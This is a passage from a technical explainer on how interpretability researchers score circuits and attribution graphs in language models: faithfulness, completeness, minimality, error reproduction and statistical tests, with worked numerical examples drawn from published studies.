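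A harder problem is that the effects of ablations can cancel. Suppose one excluded node raises the logit of "Mary" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Ablating both leaves the score unchanged, although each has a large effect. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that in a large graph, a search can pick out sets of nodes whose effects cancel so as to produce the right answer. The commenter suggests ablating at random instead of always ablating everything outside the circuit. Ablating only one of the two nodes, for example, would move the score by 3. This method requires many runs for each circuit instead of one.

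### Logit difference, KL divergence or accuracy

Yu and colleagues object to both the logit difference and KL divergence. Raw logits don't show how likely the model is to produce an answer, and a few extreme values can dominate their average. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it penalises a circuit for changes unrelated to the task. They prefer accuracy, which measures only how often the circuit gives the right answer.

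Accuracy and KL divergence can rank two circuits in opposite orders. In this invented example, the only possible answers are "Mary" and "John", and the last column compares each circuit's answers with the model's.

| | "Mary", prompt 1 | "Mary", prompt 2 | Average KL divergence | Same answer as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 52% | 90% | | |
| Circuit X | 49% | 90% | 0.001 | 50% |
| Circuit Y | 52% | 70% | 0.058 | 100% |

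Circuit X assigns almost the same probabilities as the model but gives a different answer on the first prompt. Circuit Y gives the same answers as the model on both prompts but is much less confident on the second. Which circuit is better depends on whether the claim is about the model's confidence or its answers. Reporting both measures takes almost no extra work, since they come from the same runs.

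### How averages hide bad matches

Suppose the fully ablated model has no preference between the two names, so faithfulness is simply the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

| | Model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Prompt 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

The errors on the two prompts cancel, as they can in CMD. Similarly, Miller and colleagues conclude that the 26-head circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They found that the middle half of its scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and that a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

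The order of averaging and dividing matters when the model's logit difference varies between prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so averaging first gives a faithfulness of 1. Dividing first gives 0.75 and 3, which average 1.875. Dividing first can also produce very large ratios on prompts where the model's logit difference is close to zero. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the ratio is 100, or 10,000%.

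Averaging first avoids these extreme ratios but allows errors in opposite directions to cancel. One way to avoid both problems is to take the absolute gap between circuit and model on each prompt, average the gaps, and divide by the model's average score. A perfect match would score 0. The circuit in the table scores 3 / 5 = 0.6, and the second example scores 1 / 2.25 = 0.44. Published scores use other formulas, however, so readers can't compare them with this one.

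Researchers can also look at the prompts where the circuit's output differs most from the full model's. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for the name, Greater-Than and documentation circuits, using KL divergence and counterfactual ablation. The name and documentation circuits failed to behave like the full model even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks. The worst case is a demanding standard, and it tends to get worse as the test set grows, so a high percentile, such as the gap that 95% of prompts stay below, is easier to compare between papers.

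### Why overlap with a known circuit is not enough

Comparing a new circuit with a published one does not avoid these choices, because a single missing edge can disable a circuit. If the published circuit is a chain of 20 edges from the input to the output and a method finds all but the first, the new circuit contains 95% of the published edges but receives no information from the prompt.

Hanna and colleagues tested circuits for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. When they ranked edges by a single gradient, circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges were completely unfaithful. Removing disconnected parts left the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty. The better methods all gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, an edge required for this task.

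They also tested circuits on each other's tasks. Overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated overall, at 0.86 for nodes, but largely because of pairs with very high or very low overlap. In the middle range, overlap predicted little. For example, one circuit names a country from its capital, and another names the category a word belongs to, such as gems for diamonds. Their node overlap is 0.58, meaning 58% of the nodes found in either circuit are in both. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so no single overlap figure could predict both scores.

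Hanna and colleagues suggest that an overlap measure could give more weight to important edges. This would require researchers to publish their edge scores, whereas testing a circuit directly takes only a few forward passes per prompt.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness to choose between circuits as well as to judge a finished one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of the same size is also the better one. They used four tasks in pretrained language models, including the name and Greater-Than tasks, for which other researchers had already found circuits. They also used ten small models with known mechanisms, taken from the InterpBench benchmark.

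Each circuit got two scores. The first, faithfulness, was measured by KL divergence on 100 validation prompts under counterfactual, mean or zero ablation. The second, Q, was usually the share of answers that matched the full model's on 100 other prompts, but for Greater-Than it counted valid years. Q was always measured under counterfactual ablation. A misranking occurs when the circuit with the lower Q has the better faithfulness score.

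The first experiment used no search method. The researchers replaced some of the parts in each known circuit, from a single one up to 75%, with parts from outside it. Under counterfactual ablation, faithfulness misranked 4.4–7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the pretrained tasks and 0.7–16.3% in the models with known mechanisms. Under zero ablation, it misranked 53.4% of pairs on Greater-Than, which is worse than chance, and the circuit it wrongly ranked higher scored an average of 25.5 points lower on Q. In one model with a known mechanism, faithfulness under zero ablation misranked 72% of the comparisons between the true circuit and an edited one.

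The second experiment compared circuits from four discovery methods, each run 30 times per task. EAP ranks edges by a single gradient, EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the pretrained tasks, with the average loss in Q for those pairs in brackets.

| Method | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82 points) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
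| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The largest loss, 11.75 points, is for misranked Edge-SP circuits under zero ablation. Across all methods, the misranking rates for the three kinds of ablation were 18.0%, 27.6% and 41.2% on the pretrained tasks, and 8.7%, 12.0% and 28.9% in the models with known mechanisms. Using a different metric didn't solve the problem, since under counterfactual ablation the logit difference misranked 16.4% of the pretrained pairs and a difference in probabilities misranked 17.6%.

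Many of the misrankings under counterfactual ablation involve small differences in Q. The researchers ran each of the 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement values, for 300 runs in all. On tasks with one answer per prompt, a single changed answer therefore moves Q by a third of a point, and ACDC's average loss of 0.87 points amounts to fewer than three changed answers. The researchers set no minimum gap in these experiments, so some pairs might switch order on a new sample of prompts. In the first experiment, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings on pretrained tasks under counterfactual ablation led to a loss of at least 5 points, compared with 10,607 of 16,234 under zero ablation.

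Zero and mean ablation are also at a disadvantage because Q itself uses counterfactual ablation. Their higher rates show that the tests favour different circuits, but not which test is closest to the model's normal operation. Geng and colleagues defend Q by pointing out that the true circuits in the models with known mechanisms score at least 97%, but acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using its mechanism.

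They attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The nodes in a circuit still receive input from the ablated parts, so they compute with values they wouldn't normally get. A circuit may score well because it happens to work with those values. To test this, they selected 100 misrankings that held on both the validation and test prompts and had a gap in Q of at least half a point. They restored some of the signals outside the circuits to their values in the intact model and measured faithfulness again. For each pair, they tried up to 50 sets of signals on the validation prompts, then confirmed the successful ones on the test prompts.

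This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings, including 49 of the 50 from counterfactual ablation. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the connections into a single node. This is good evidence that the replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. The evidence would be stronger with a control that ran the same search on correctly ranked pairs, because 50 attempts might also reverse some of those.

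Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a new score, since the restored signals may supply information that the circuit should compute itself. They consider how to isolate a circuit without distorting its inputs an unsolved problem. For now, a researcher choosing between circuits of equal size can compare their answers on fresh prompts and check whether the ranking holds under another ablation. These checks require extra prompts and runs, and they may not settle small differences.

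### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A circuit that explains a model should reproduce the model's mistakes. Most tests hardly measure this because the model is usually right. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on the name task, GPT-2 small got 884 of 100,000 prompts wrong. A circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its errors.

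They therefore measured agreement separately on the prompts the model got right and the ones it got wrong. Under mean ablation, the four kinds of circuit for the name task reproduced 97.3–99.5% of the right answers but only 11.4–41.7% of the errors. The 26-head circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. Because there were only two names to choose from, it gave the right answer on the other 84.8% of the prompts the model got wrong. Except for the largest, which had 6,498 edges, the automated circuits did little better, even though their search methods aimed to match the model's probabilities and not the correct answers.

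The type of ablation also affects these results. Counterfactual ablation raised the 26-head circuit's agreement on errors to 40.6%, but its agreement on correct answers fell to about 91%. The gap between the two figures can therefore shrink because the circuit has become worse at the task, so a paper should report both figures.

The rarity of errors may not fully explain why they are harder to reproduce, because the gap also appears where errors are common. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the model Gemma 2 2B gave wrong answers to 38% of the examples used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

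Another possible reason for the gap is that a model's top two options are closer when it is wrong, so a small disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with right answers on which the top option had a similar lead. For a Llama circuit on ARC-Challenge, agreement on right answers fell from 80.0% overall to 46.7% on the matched examples, below the 54.9% for errors. Close decisions therefore explain the gap in some cases, but a gap remained in every circuit they tested on the name task.

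Giving errors more weight during the search improves agreement on errors but reduces agreement on right answers. When errors made up half of the total weight in ACDC, agreement on the name task rose from 9.3% to 37.0% for errors and fell from 98.7% to 91.0% for right answers. If 0.88% of prompts are errors, overall agreement would fall from about 98% to 91%.

Adding missing parts to the circuit worked better. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads, at particular token positions, that would help the 26-head circuit reproduce the model's errors, and added 63 head-position pairs. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Similar random additions reached a median of 29.3% agreement on errors, so part of the gain came from making the circuit larger. They also tried shifting the output towards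 the wrong name until agreement on right answers fell by the same amount, but this reproduced only 20.4% of errors.

The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors than the original circuit did. Heads in the original circuit normally make the model less likely to repeat the giver's name. The components added to the larger circuit changed these heads' output, and feeding the changed output into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. Some of the influence came from the object in the sentence. Replacing the information from words such as "bone" with that from "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 answers. The original circuit omitted this influence, and a logit difference averaged over prompts that the model mostly answered correctly barely reflected it.

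The repair makes the circuit much larger and harder to explain. The test also needs enough errors to measure, so Zhang and colleagues left out two tasks that had only five and seven. They consider agreement on errors necessary but not sufficient, because a circuit could make the same mistake for a different reason.

### Testing on reworded versions of the task

The score may also depend on how the researcher phrased the prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created 32 versions of four tasks by changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter. For example, one version of the name task has three people instead of two. For each version, they used integrated gradients to find a circuit, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested the circuit on related versions.

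There were 136 pairs of versions across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other version. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did. A circuit counted as failing if it scored lower than the version's own circuit by more than the estimated sampling noise, so some failures may be small.

A circuit found on one version of a task can be much less faithful on another. In one task, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must then say what a given box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. Transfer generally got worse as the positions moved further apart. In a simple sequence-copying task, however, circuits transferred in both directions between every pair of versions.

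Scores could fall below zero when the researchers tested a circuit on a different task rather than on another version of the same task. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A negative score means the circuit favours the counterfactual answer more strongly than the fully ablated model does.

These two circuits don't explain each other's behaviour, but a search on an equal mix of both tasks produced a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Of its edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the box circuit. A high score on a varied set of prompts therefore doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism for all of them.

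Failure to transfer is also weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it may seem, because a circuit found on one version can lack edges that the other version needs, even if most of the mechanism is the same. The median overlap between circuits was only modestly higher for pairs that transferred in both directions (0.54) than for pairs that transferred in neither (0.45).

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their attribution scores and finding a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs with no transfer, the grouping largely separated the two versions. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits also worked on clearly different versions, compared with two when the prompts were grouped at random. For the other pairs, grouping by attribution wasn't consistently better than random grouping. The researcher also has to choose the number of groups, work out what the prompts in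 each have in common, and decide which circuit applies to a new prompt. Testing a single circuit on a few reworded versions is much simpler, and shows how far its score holds beyond the original prompts.

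## Testing for missing and unnecessary parts

A faithfulness test runs the circuit on its own, so it can't detect a missing part if the circuit works without it. In the earlier example, either of two heads, A and B, could supply "Mary" on its own. A circuit that contains only A gives the right answer on every prompt and has a faithfulness of 1, but it leaves out half of the mechanism. Adding B would make the circuit larger without raising its score, so a search for small, faithful circuits will drop one of the two heads. Anyone relying on this circuit would expect the model to fail without A, but B would still supply the name.

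### AND, OR and additive gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* describes three ways a node can combine inputs from other nodes. In an AND gate, the receiving node responds only if all of its senders are active. In an OR gate, one active sender is enough. In an additive gate, or ADDER, each sender contributes its own amount.

The paper builds all three gates in a one-layer transformer with two heads. Each head writes 1, except in the additive gate, where the second head writes 1.5. A function then turns the sum x into the output. Ablating a head sets its contribution to zero.

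| Gate | Output | Both heads | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Removing either head from the intact model lowers the AND gate's output from 1 to 0, so both heads look important. The OR gate's output stays at 1, so neither of its heads does. Restoring either head to a fully ablated model raises the OR gate's output from 0 to 1 but leaves the AND gate's output at 0. Removing parts therefore reveals complete AND gates, and restoring parts reveals complete OR gates. Both methods reveal additive gates, whose output changes in either experiment.

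Most search methods remove parts, but they handle an OR gate differently. ACDC makes each removal permanent before it tests the next edge. It discards the first edge of the OR gate because removing it doesn't change the output, then keeps the second because the output now depends on it. The search order therefore determines which edge survives. Edge Pruning also tends to keep one edge, and its starting values determine which. Ranking edges by a single gradient misses both, because the OR function is flat when both heads are active.

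The paper solves this by running each method in both directions. It labels an edge as AND if only the removal search finds it, as OR if only the restoring search finds it, and as additive if both do. These labels are reliable only if the two searches are equally strict. If the removal search kept far more edges than the restoring search, many additive edges would appear only in the removal search and be mislabeled as AND. The researchers therefore keep the same number of edges in both. Their measurements on a 100-edge circuit for the name task support this choice, but it is an assumption for other circuits and tasks.

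They checked the labels in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges that lead into the same node. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing a single edge had little effect. For additive gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one. In the name task, the OR gates almost always joined heads that do the same job, such as several induction heads, which recognise repeated text. The AND gates usually joined heads with different jobs.

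The researchers also built circuits from the sum of the two effects and compared them with removal-only circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Ablating the combined circuits damaged the model more on all three tasks, which suggests that they contained more of the redundant parts. But with ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined circuits were only about as faithful as the removal-only ones. This fits the gate analysis, since a faithful circuit needs only one edge of each OR gate. It also means that faithfulness is no reason to prefer the more complete circuit.

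### Removing the same parts from the circuit and the model

Wang and colleagues' completeness test removes the same nodes from the circuit C and the full model M. For any set K of nodes in the circuit, it measures the gap

|m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)|

where m is again the logit difference. If the circuit is complete, this gap should be small for every K. In the example with two copying heads, the circuit contains only A. Removing A leaves the circuit with nothing, but the model still has B, so the gap is large.

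If K is empty, the formula gives the gap between the circuit and the model, which faithfulness also measures. If K is the whole circuit, it gives |m(∅) − m(M∖C)|, the absolute value of the complement score's numerator. Every other subset K tests the circuit with only some of its parts removed.

There are too many subsets to test them all. A circuit with n parts has 2ⁿ subsets, which is about 67 million for the 26-head circuit and a 122-digit number for the 402-edge ACDC circuit on the same task. Testing each subset requires two ablation experiments over the whole set of prompts.

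Testing a random sample of subsets can miss a backup. Suppose a backup shows up only when three particular heads are removed and ten others still work. If each head has an even chance of being in K, one subset in 2¹³ = 8,192 meets that condition, and a sample of 500 has about a 6% chance of including one. A researcher who knows what the heads do can instead remove all the heads with the same job and may find the backup in one test, but automated searches usually don't show what the heads in a circuit do.

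### What the complement score misses

Because of these difficulties, many papers report the complement score instead, which takes only one experiment per circuit. It detects the simple case above, since ablating a circuit that contains only A leaves B working and gives a complement score of 1.

The score can miss a backup that depends on a node in the circuit. Suppose head D identifies which name appears twice, and both A and B depend on its output to copy the right name. The model answers correctly if D works and at least one of A and B works. Suppose also that the circuit contains only D and A, and that 1 represents the right answer and 0 represents no preference.

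| Removed from both | Circuit (D, A) | Model (D, A, B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a complement score of 0, both perfect, even though B is missing. The complement score is 0 because ablating the circuit removes D, which B needs to work. Removing A alone is the only test that reveals B. Something similar could happen in GPT-2 small, where *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* finds that the main name-copying heads and their backups receive input from the same type of earlier head.

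The complement score also fails to show whether an AND gate is complete, because removing any one of its edges stops it. Faithfulness does show this, since an AND gate needs all of its edges to work. The paper's analysis implies that a circuit with perfect scores on both tests contains every edge of every gate, if each gate feeds the output directly. The example with D doesn't meet this condition, because one gate feeds another.

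A very low complement score can be misleading too. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found that ablating the published name and Greater-Than circuits changed the model's behaviour more than ablating the entire model. This happened with counterfactual ablation but not with zero ablation. This may be because a fully ablated model processes only the counterfactual prompt, while ablating just the circuit mixes activations from two prompts. If the mixture lowers the logit difference below that of the fully ablated model, the complement score is negative. A lower score therefore indicates a more complete circuit only down to zero.

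### Redundancy in a sparse language model

*Sparse Transformer* gives both scores for 16 circuits in a small language model trained on children's stories. Only eight neurons in each MLP are active at any token, which makes it easier to find small circuits. With 20 neurons per circuit, the mean faithfulness was 1.01 and the median complement ratio was 0.12. As noted earlier, more of the circuits did well on faithfulness than on the complement ratio. Five examples show how the two scores can differ:

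| Word to predict | Faithfulness | Complement ratio |
|---|---|---|
| better | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| eat | 1.010 | 0.142 |
| read | 0.976 | 0.378 |
| mirror | 1.000 | 0.625 |
| door | 0.906 | 0.711 |

The "mirror" and "door" circuits both have high complement ratios, but probably for different reasons. The "mirror" circuit reproduces the prediction fully, and its complement ratio stays above 0.2 even with 50 neurons, so the rest of the model seems to contain another way of making the prediction. The "door" circuit is too small. It needs 49 neurons to reach a faithfulness of 0.95, and at that size its complement ratio drops to 0.016.

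These ratios aren't directly comparable with the normalised complement score. They divide the word's probability after ablating the circuit by its original probability, without first subtracting its probability in the fully ablated model from both. If ablating a circuit lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.196, the ratio is 0.20. If the word's probability in the fully ablated model is 0.10, the normalised score is (0.196 − 0.10) / (0.98 − 0.10) = 0.11.

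A probability ratio can also make an important circuit look unimportant when the model is very confident. Three neurons give the "mirror" circuit a faithfulness of 0.961, and ablating them leaves a ratio of 0.905. The researchers attribute high ratios like this to redundant pathways, but the ablation has a large effect on the odds of "mirror", which fall from about 1,000 to 1 (a probability of 99.9%) to about 9 to 1.

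### Four grades of minimality

Neither score penalises unnecessary parts. The whole model, which is useless as a small circuit, has a faithfulness of 1 and a complement score of 0. Testing for minimality requires checking which parts a researcher could remove.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define four grades of minimality. Each assumes a test that a circuit either passes or fails, such as keeping its output within a set distance of the model's. They illustrate the grades with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes:

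v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂

v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or, which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1, so two equal values cancel. The network combines all six nodes with ⊕, and everything cancels except x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if it outputs x₂ for every input when the nodes outside it contribute 0.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
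|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its parts makes it fail | v₁ to v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part makes it fail | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of parts makes it fail | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

Quasi-minimality is a very weak requirement. The whole network meets it because removing v₁ breaks the network, even though v₆ does nothing. The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit is v₁ to v₅, but that circuit is also locally minimal.

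The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ fails if any one node is removed. But v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, so removing both leaves v₁, which gives the right output alone. The circuit of v₂ and v₄ has no nodes that can be removed without breaking it, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ and neither node gives x₂ alone. This circuit is still twice as large as the smallest faithful circuit, v₁ alone.

A search that removes one part at a time can therefore stop far too early. If it goes from v₆ back to v₁, it removes v₆ and then can't remove any other single node. It ends with five nodes when one would be enough, and repeating the search doesn't help.

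Finding a circuit that meets a stronger standard of minimality usually takes more tests. In GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, a binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit needs about 15 tests, while repeated passes that guarantee local minimality could need up to 528 million.

A single pass can guarantee subset-minimality if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, a property Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. Language-model circuits often lack it because some parts make the right answer less likely. For instance, when Shi and colleagues gradually removed edges from the name circuit, its faithfulness rose at some points and fell at others. If a paper calls such a circuit "minimal" after removing edges one at a time, a much smaller faithful circuit may still exist.

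To look for the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues first find sets of nodes whose joint removal makes every circuit fail. In the example with heads D, A and B, removing either D alone or A and B together has this effect, so a faithful circuit must contain D and at least one of A and B. The smallest choices are D with A and D with B. If monotonicity holds, this method gives the smallest faithful circuit once enough sets are included. The researchers considered sets of up to three nodes, which gives a lower limit on circuit size. Some of their one-at-a-time searches found circuits of that size, so no smaller circuit could pass the same test.

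Each of the two smallest circuits in this example leaves out one of the two copying heads. Whenever a model has a backup, then, the smallest faithful circuit is incomplete. A researcher who wants the circuit to include backups has to require it to pass a completeness test, as well as be faithful, before searching for the smallest one.

### What a proof can guarantee

A faithfulness test on 100 prompts covers only those prompts and the replacement values used. Hadad and colleagues instead prove a limit on how far a circuit's output can differ from the model's over a continuous range of cases. They offer two kinds of guarantee:

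- An input guarantee fixes the replacement values and covers every input within a set distance of the chosen examples.
- A patching guarantee fixes the examples and covers every replacement value that the ablated parts can produce on inputs from a set region.

The search removes a part only if it can prove that the circuit's output never differs from the network's by more than the chosen tolerance. The proof joins the network to a copy that contains only the circuit, then compares their outputs using a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output over a whole region.

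They tested the input guarantee on small image classifiers, using 100 batches of examples for each dataset. The units were neurons for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For the other three datasets, they were convolutional filters, which detect local patterns in an image. The researchers compared the proven circuits with ones that had met the same tolerance only on sampled inputs.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held over the whole region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proven | Average time for the proven circuit |
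|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All of the proven circuits held over the whole region, as the method requires, and they were on average only 2–26% larger than circuits found by sampling. The main drawback of the guarantee is the extra computing time, since sampling took less than half a second per circuit. In a separate experiment on replacement values, only 33–63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation met the patching guarantee.

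The guarantees apply only to the chosen region and tolerance. They also cover only the output, so a circuit that meets them could still omit a backup or reach the same answer by a different mechanism. None of the tested networks was a language model. Verifying transformers remains a major challenge, according to the paper, so researchers who study circuits in language models still have to rely on samples of prompts.

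### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi and colleagues developed five tests that work with such samples. Each starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the test rejects if the data contradict it strongly enough. In the first three tests, the null hypothesis describes a good circuit, so a circuit passes if the hypothesis isn't rejected. A circuit passes the last two tests if they reject their null hypotheses.

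| Test | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40–60% of prompts |
| Independence | The model's scores with the circuit ablated are unrelated to its normal scores |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing an unnecessary edge in over 90% of comparisons |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time |
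| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random one at most 90% of the time |

The minimality test needs examples of unnecessary edges, but nobody knows in advance which edges are unnecessary. Shi and colleagues create some by adding a random path to the circuit. They remove one of the new edges, record how much the score changes, and repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times to see how much difference an unnecessary edge typically makes. The test considers the circuit's edges one at a time, so passing it can at most support local minimality.

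They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from compiled transformers, whose true circuits are known. The other four were for the name task, the Greater-Than task, completing Python documentation, and induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The results of the first three tests were:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
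| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The paper gives conflicting results on whether the documentation circuit is minimal. The main results list it as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges mattered significantly more than unnecessary edges.

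In the equivalence test, the name circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, and the other three circuits from trained models did so on 3–10%. The test counts how often each outscores the other but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored slightly lower than the model on every prompt would fail. The invented circuit from earlier, which scored 8 and 2 where the model scored 5 and 5, would outscore the model half the time, which is the ideal result. The compiled circuits match their models exactly, so the researchers count them as equivalent without running the test.

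The independence test has a similar limitation. A circuit would pass if ablating it left the model with the same high score on every prompt, because a constant score doesn't vary with the intact model's score. The model could still do the task without the circuit. A pass can also mean that there was too little data to detect a relationship. The induction circuit passed with a p-value of 0.669 on a dataset of 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a real problem.

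The minimality failures were large enough to matter in practice. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges, and about a fifth of the name circuit's edges, with little effect on faithfulness. They removed the least important edges first, so removing the same number of other edges might reduce faithfulness more.

All four circuits from trained models did better in comparisons with random circuits. The name and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the documentation and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. These results are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because even a large random circuit can be useless if it lacks one essential edge. Ablating any of the four circuits also did significantly more damage than ablating random circuits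 of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include any of the model's edges, this was no longer true of the documentation circuit.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the name circuit is also missing parts. In the repair described earlier, they had to add some before the circuit reproduced most of the model's errors. The published circuit therefore seems to include edges that hardly affect its average score and to lack parts that explain many of the model's mistakes. Some of those edges might also matter for the mistakes, so researchers should recheck a circuit's agreement with the model on errors after pruning it.

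## Scoring attribution graphs built from learned features

All the tests described so far ablate parts of the original model. An attribution graph built with transcoders instead describes a copy of the model in which transcoder features replace the MLPs. The copy is imperfect, so a graph that describes it accurately can still be misleading about the original model. Researchers therefore score how much of the graph runs through features that a person could interpret, and separately check whether the copy behaves like the original.

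### What the transcoders miss

Ameisen and colleagues mostly use cross-layer transcoders, whose features each read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, whereas features in a per-layer transcoder write only to their own layer. For an 18-layer research model, they trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active at each token. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. When the transcoder replaced all of the MLPs, the top prediction matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded very easy predictions.

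To explain the model's output on a particular prompt, they correct the copy by adding back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's approximation at every layer and token position. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors, as described earlier. The corrected copy produces exactly the same output as the original only because the corrections force it to, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right.

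Each correction appears in the graph as an error node. It feeds into later nodes but has no inputs, because nothing in the graph explains where the correction came from. It also has no readable meaning. In one example, a model refuses a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what led to the refusal. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replicated the method on open models with researchers from several organisations. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, they report that error nodes often block attempts to trace important circuits.

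### The replacement score and the graph completeness score

Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores for how much of a graph avoids error nodes. Both use the influences that their pruning method calculates. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give the formulas for a graph with a single output t:

replacement score = sum over input tokens e of B(t, e)

graph completeness score = sum over v of [ B(t, v) · f(v) ] / sum over v of B(t, v)

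B(t, v) is the influence of node v on the output along all paths, and f(v) is the share of v's input that doesn't come from error nodes. In the second formula, v runs over the features and the output, which has a weight of 1. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The graph completeness score doesn't test whether a circuit is complete in the sense used earlier, because it doesn't involve ablating the circuit.

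An invented graph has one input, two features (A and B), one error node and one output.

| Node | Weights of its inputs | Share not from the error node | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | Input 2, error node 2 | 50% | 0.6 |
| Feature B | Feature A 3, error node 1 | 75% | 0.8 |
| Output | Feature B 4, error node 1 | 80% | 1 |

Only one path leads from the input to the output, through A and then B, so the replacement score is 0.5 · 0.75 · 0.8 = 0.30. The other 70% of the influence starts at the error node. The graph completeness score is (0.6 · 0.5 + 0.8 · 0.75 + 1 · 0.8) / (0.6 + 0.8 + 1) = 1.7 / 2.4 = 0.71.

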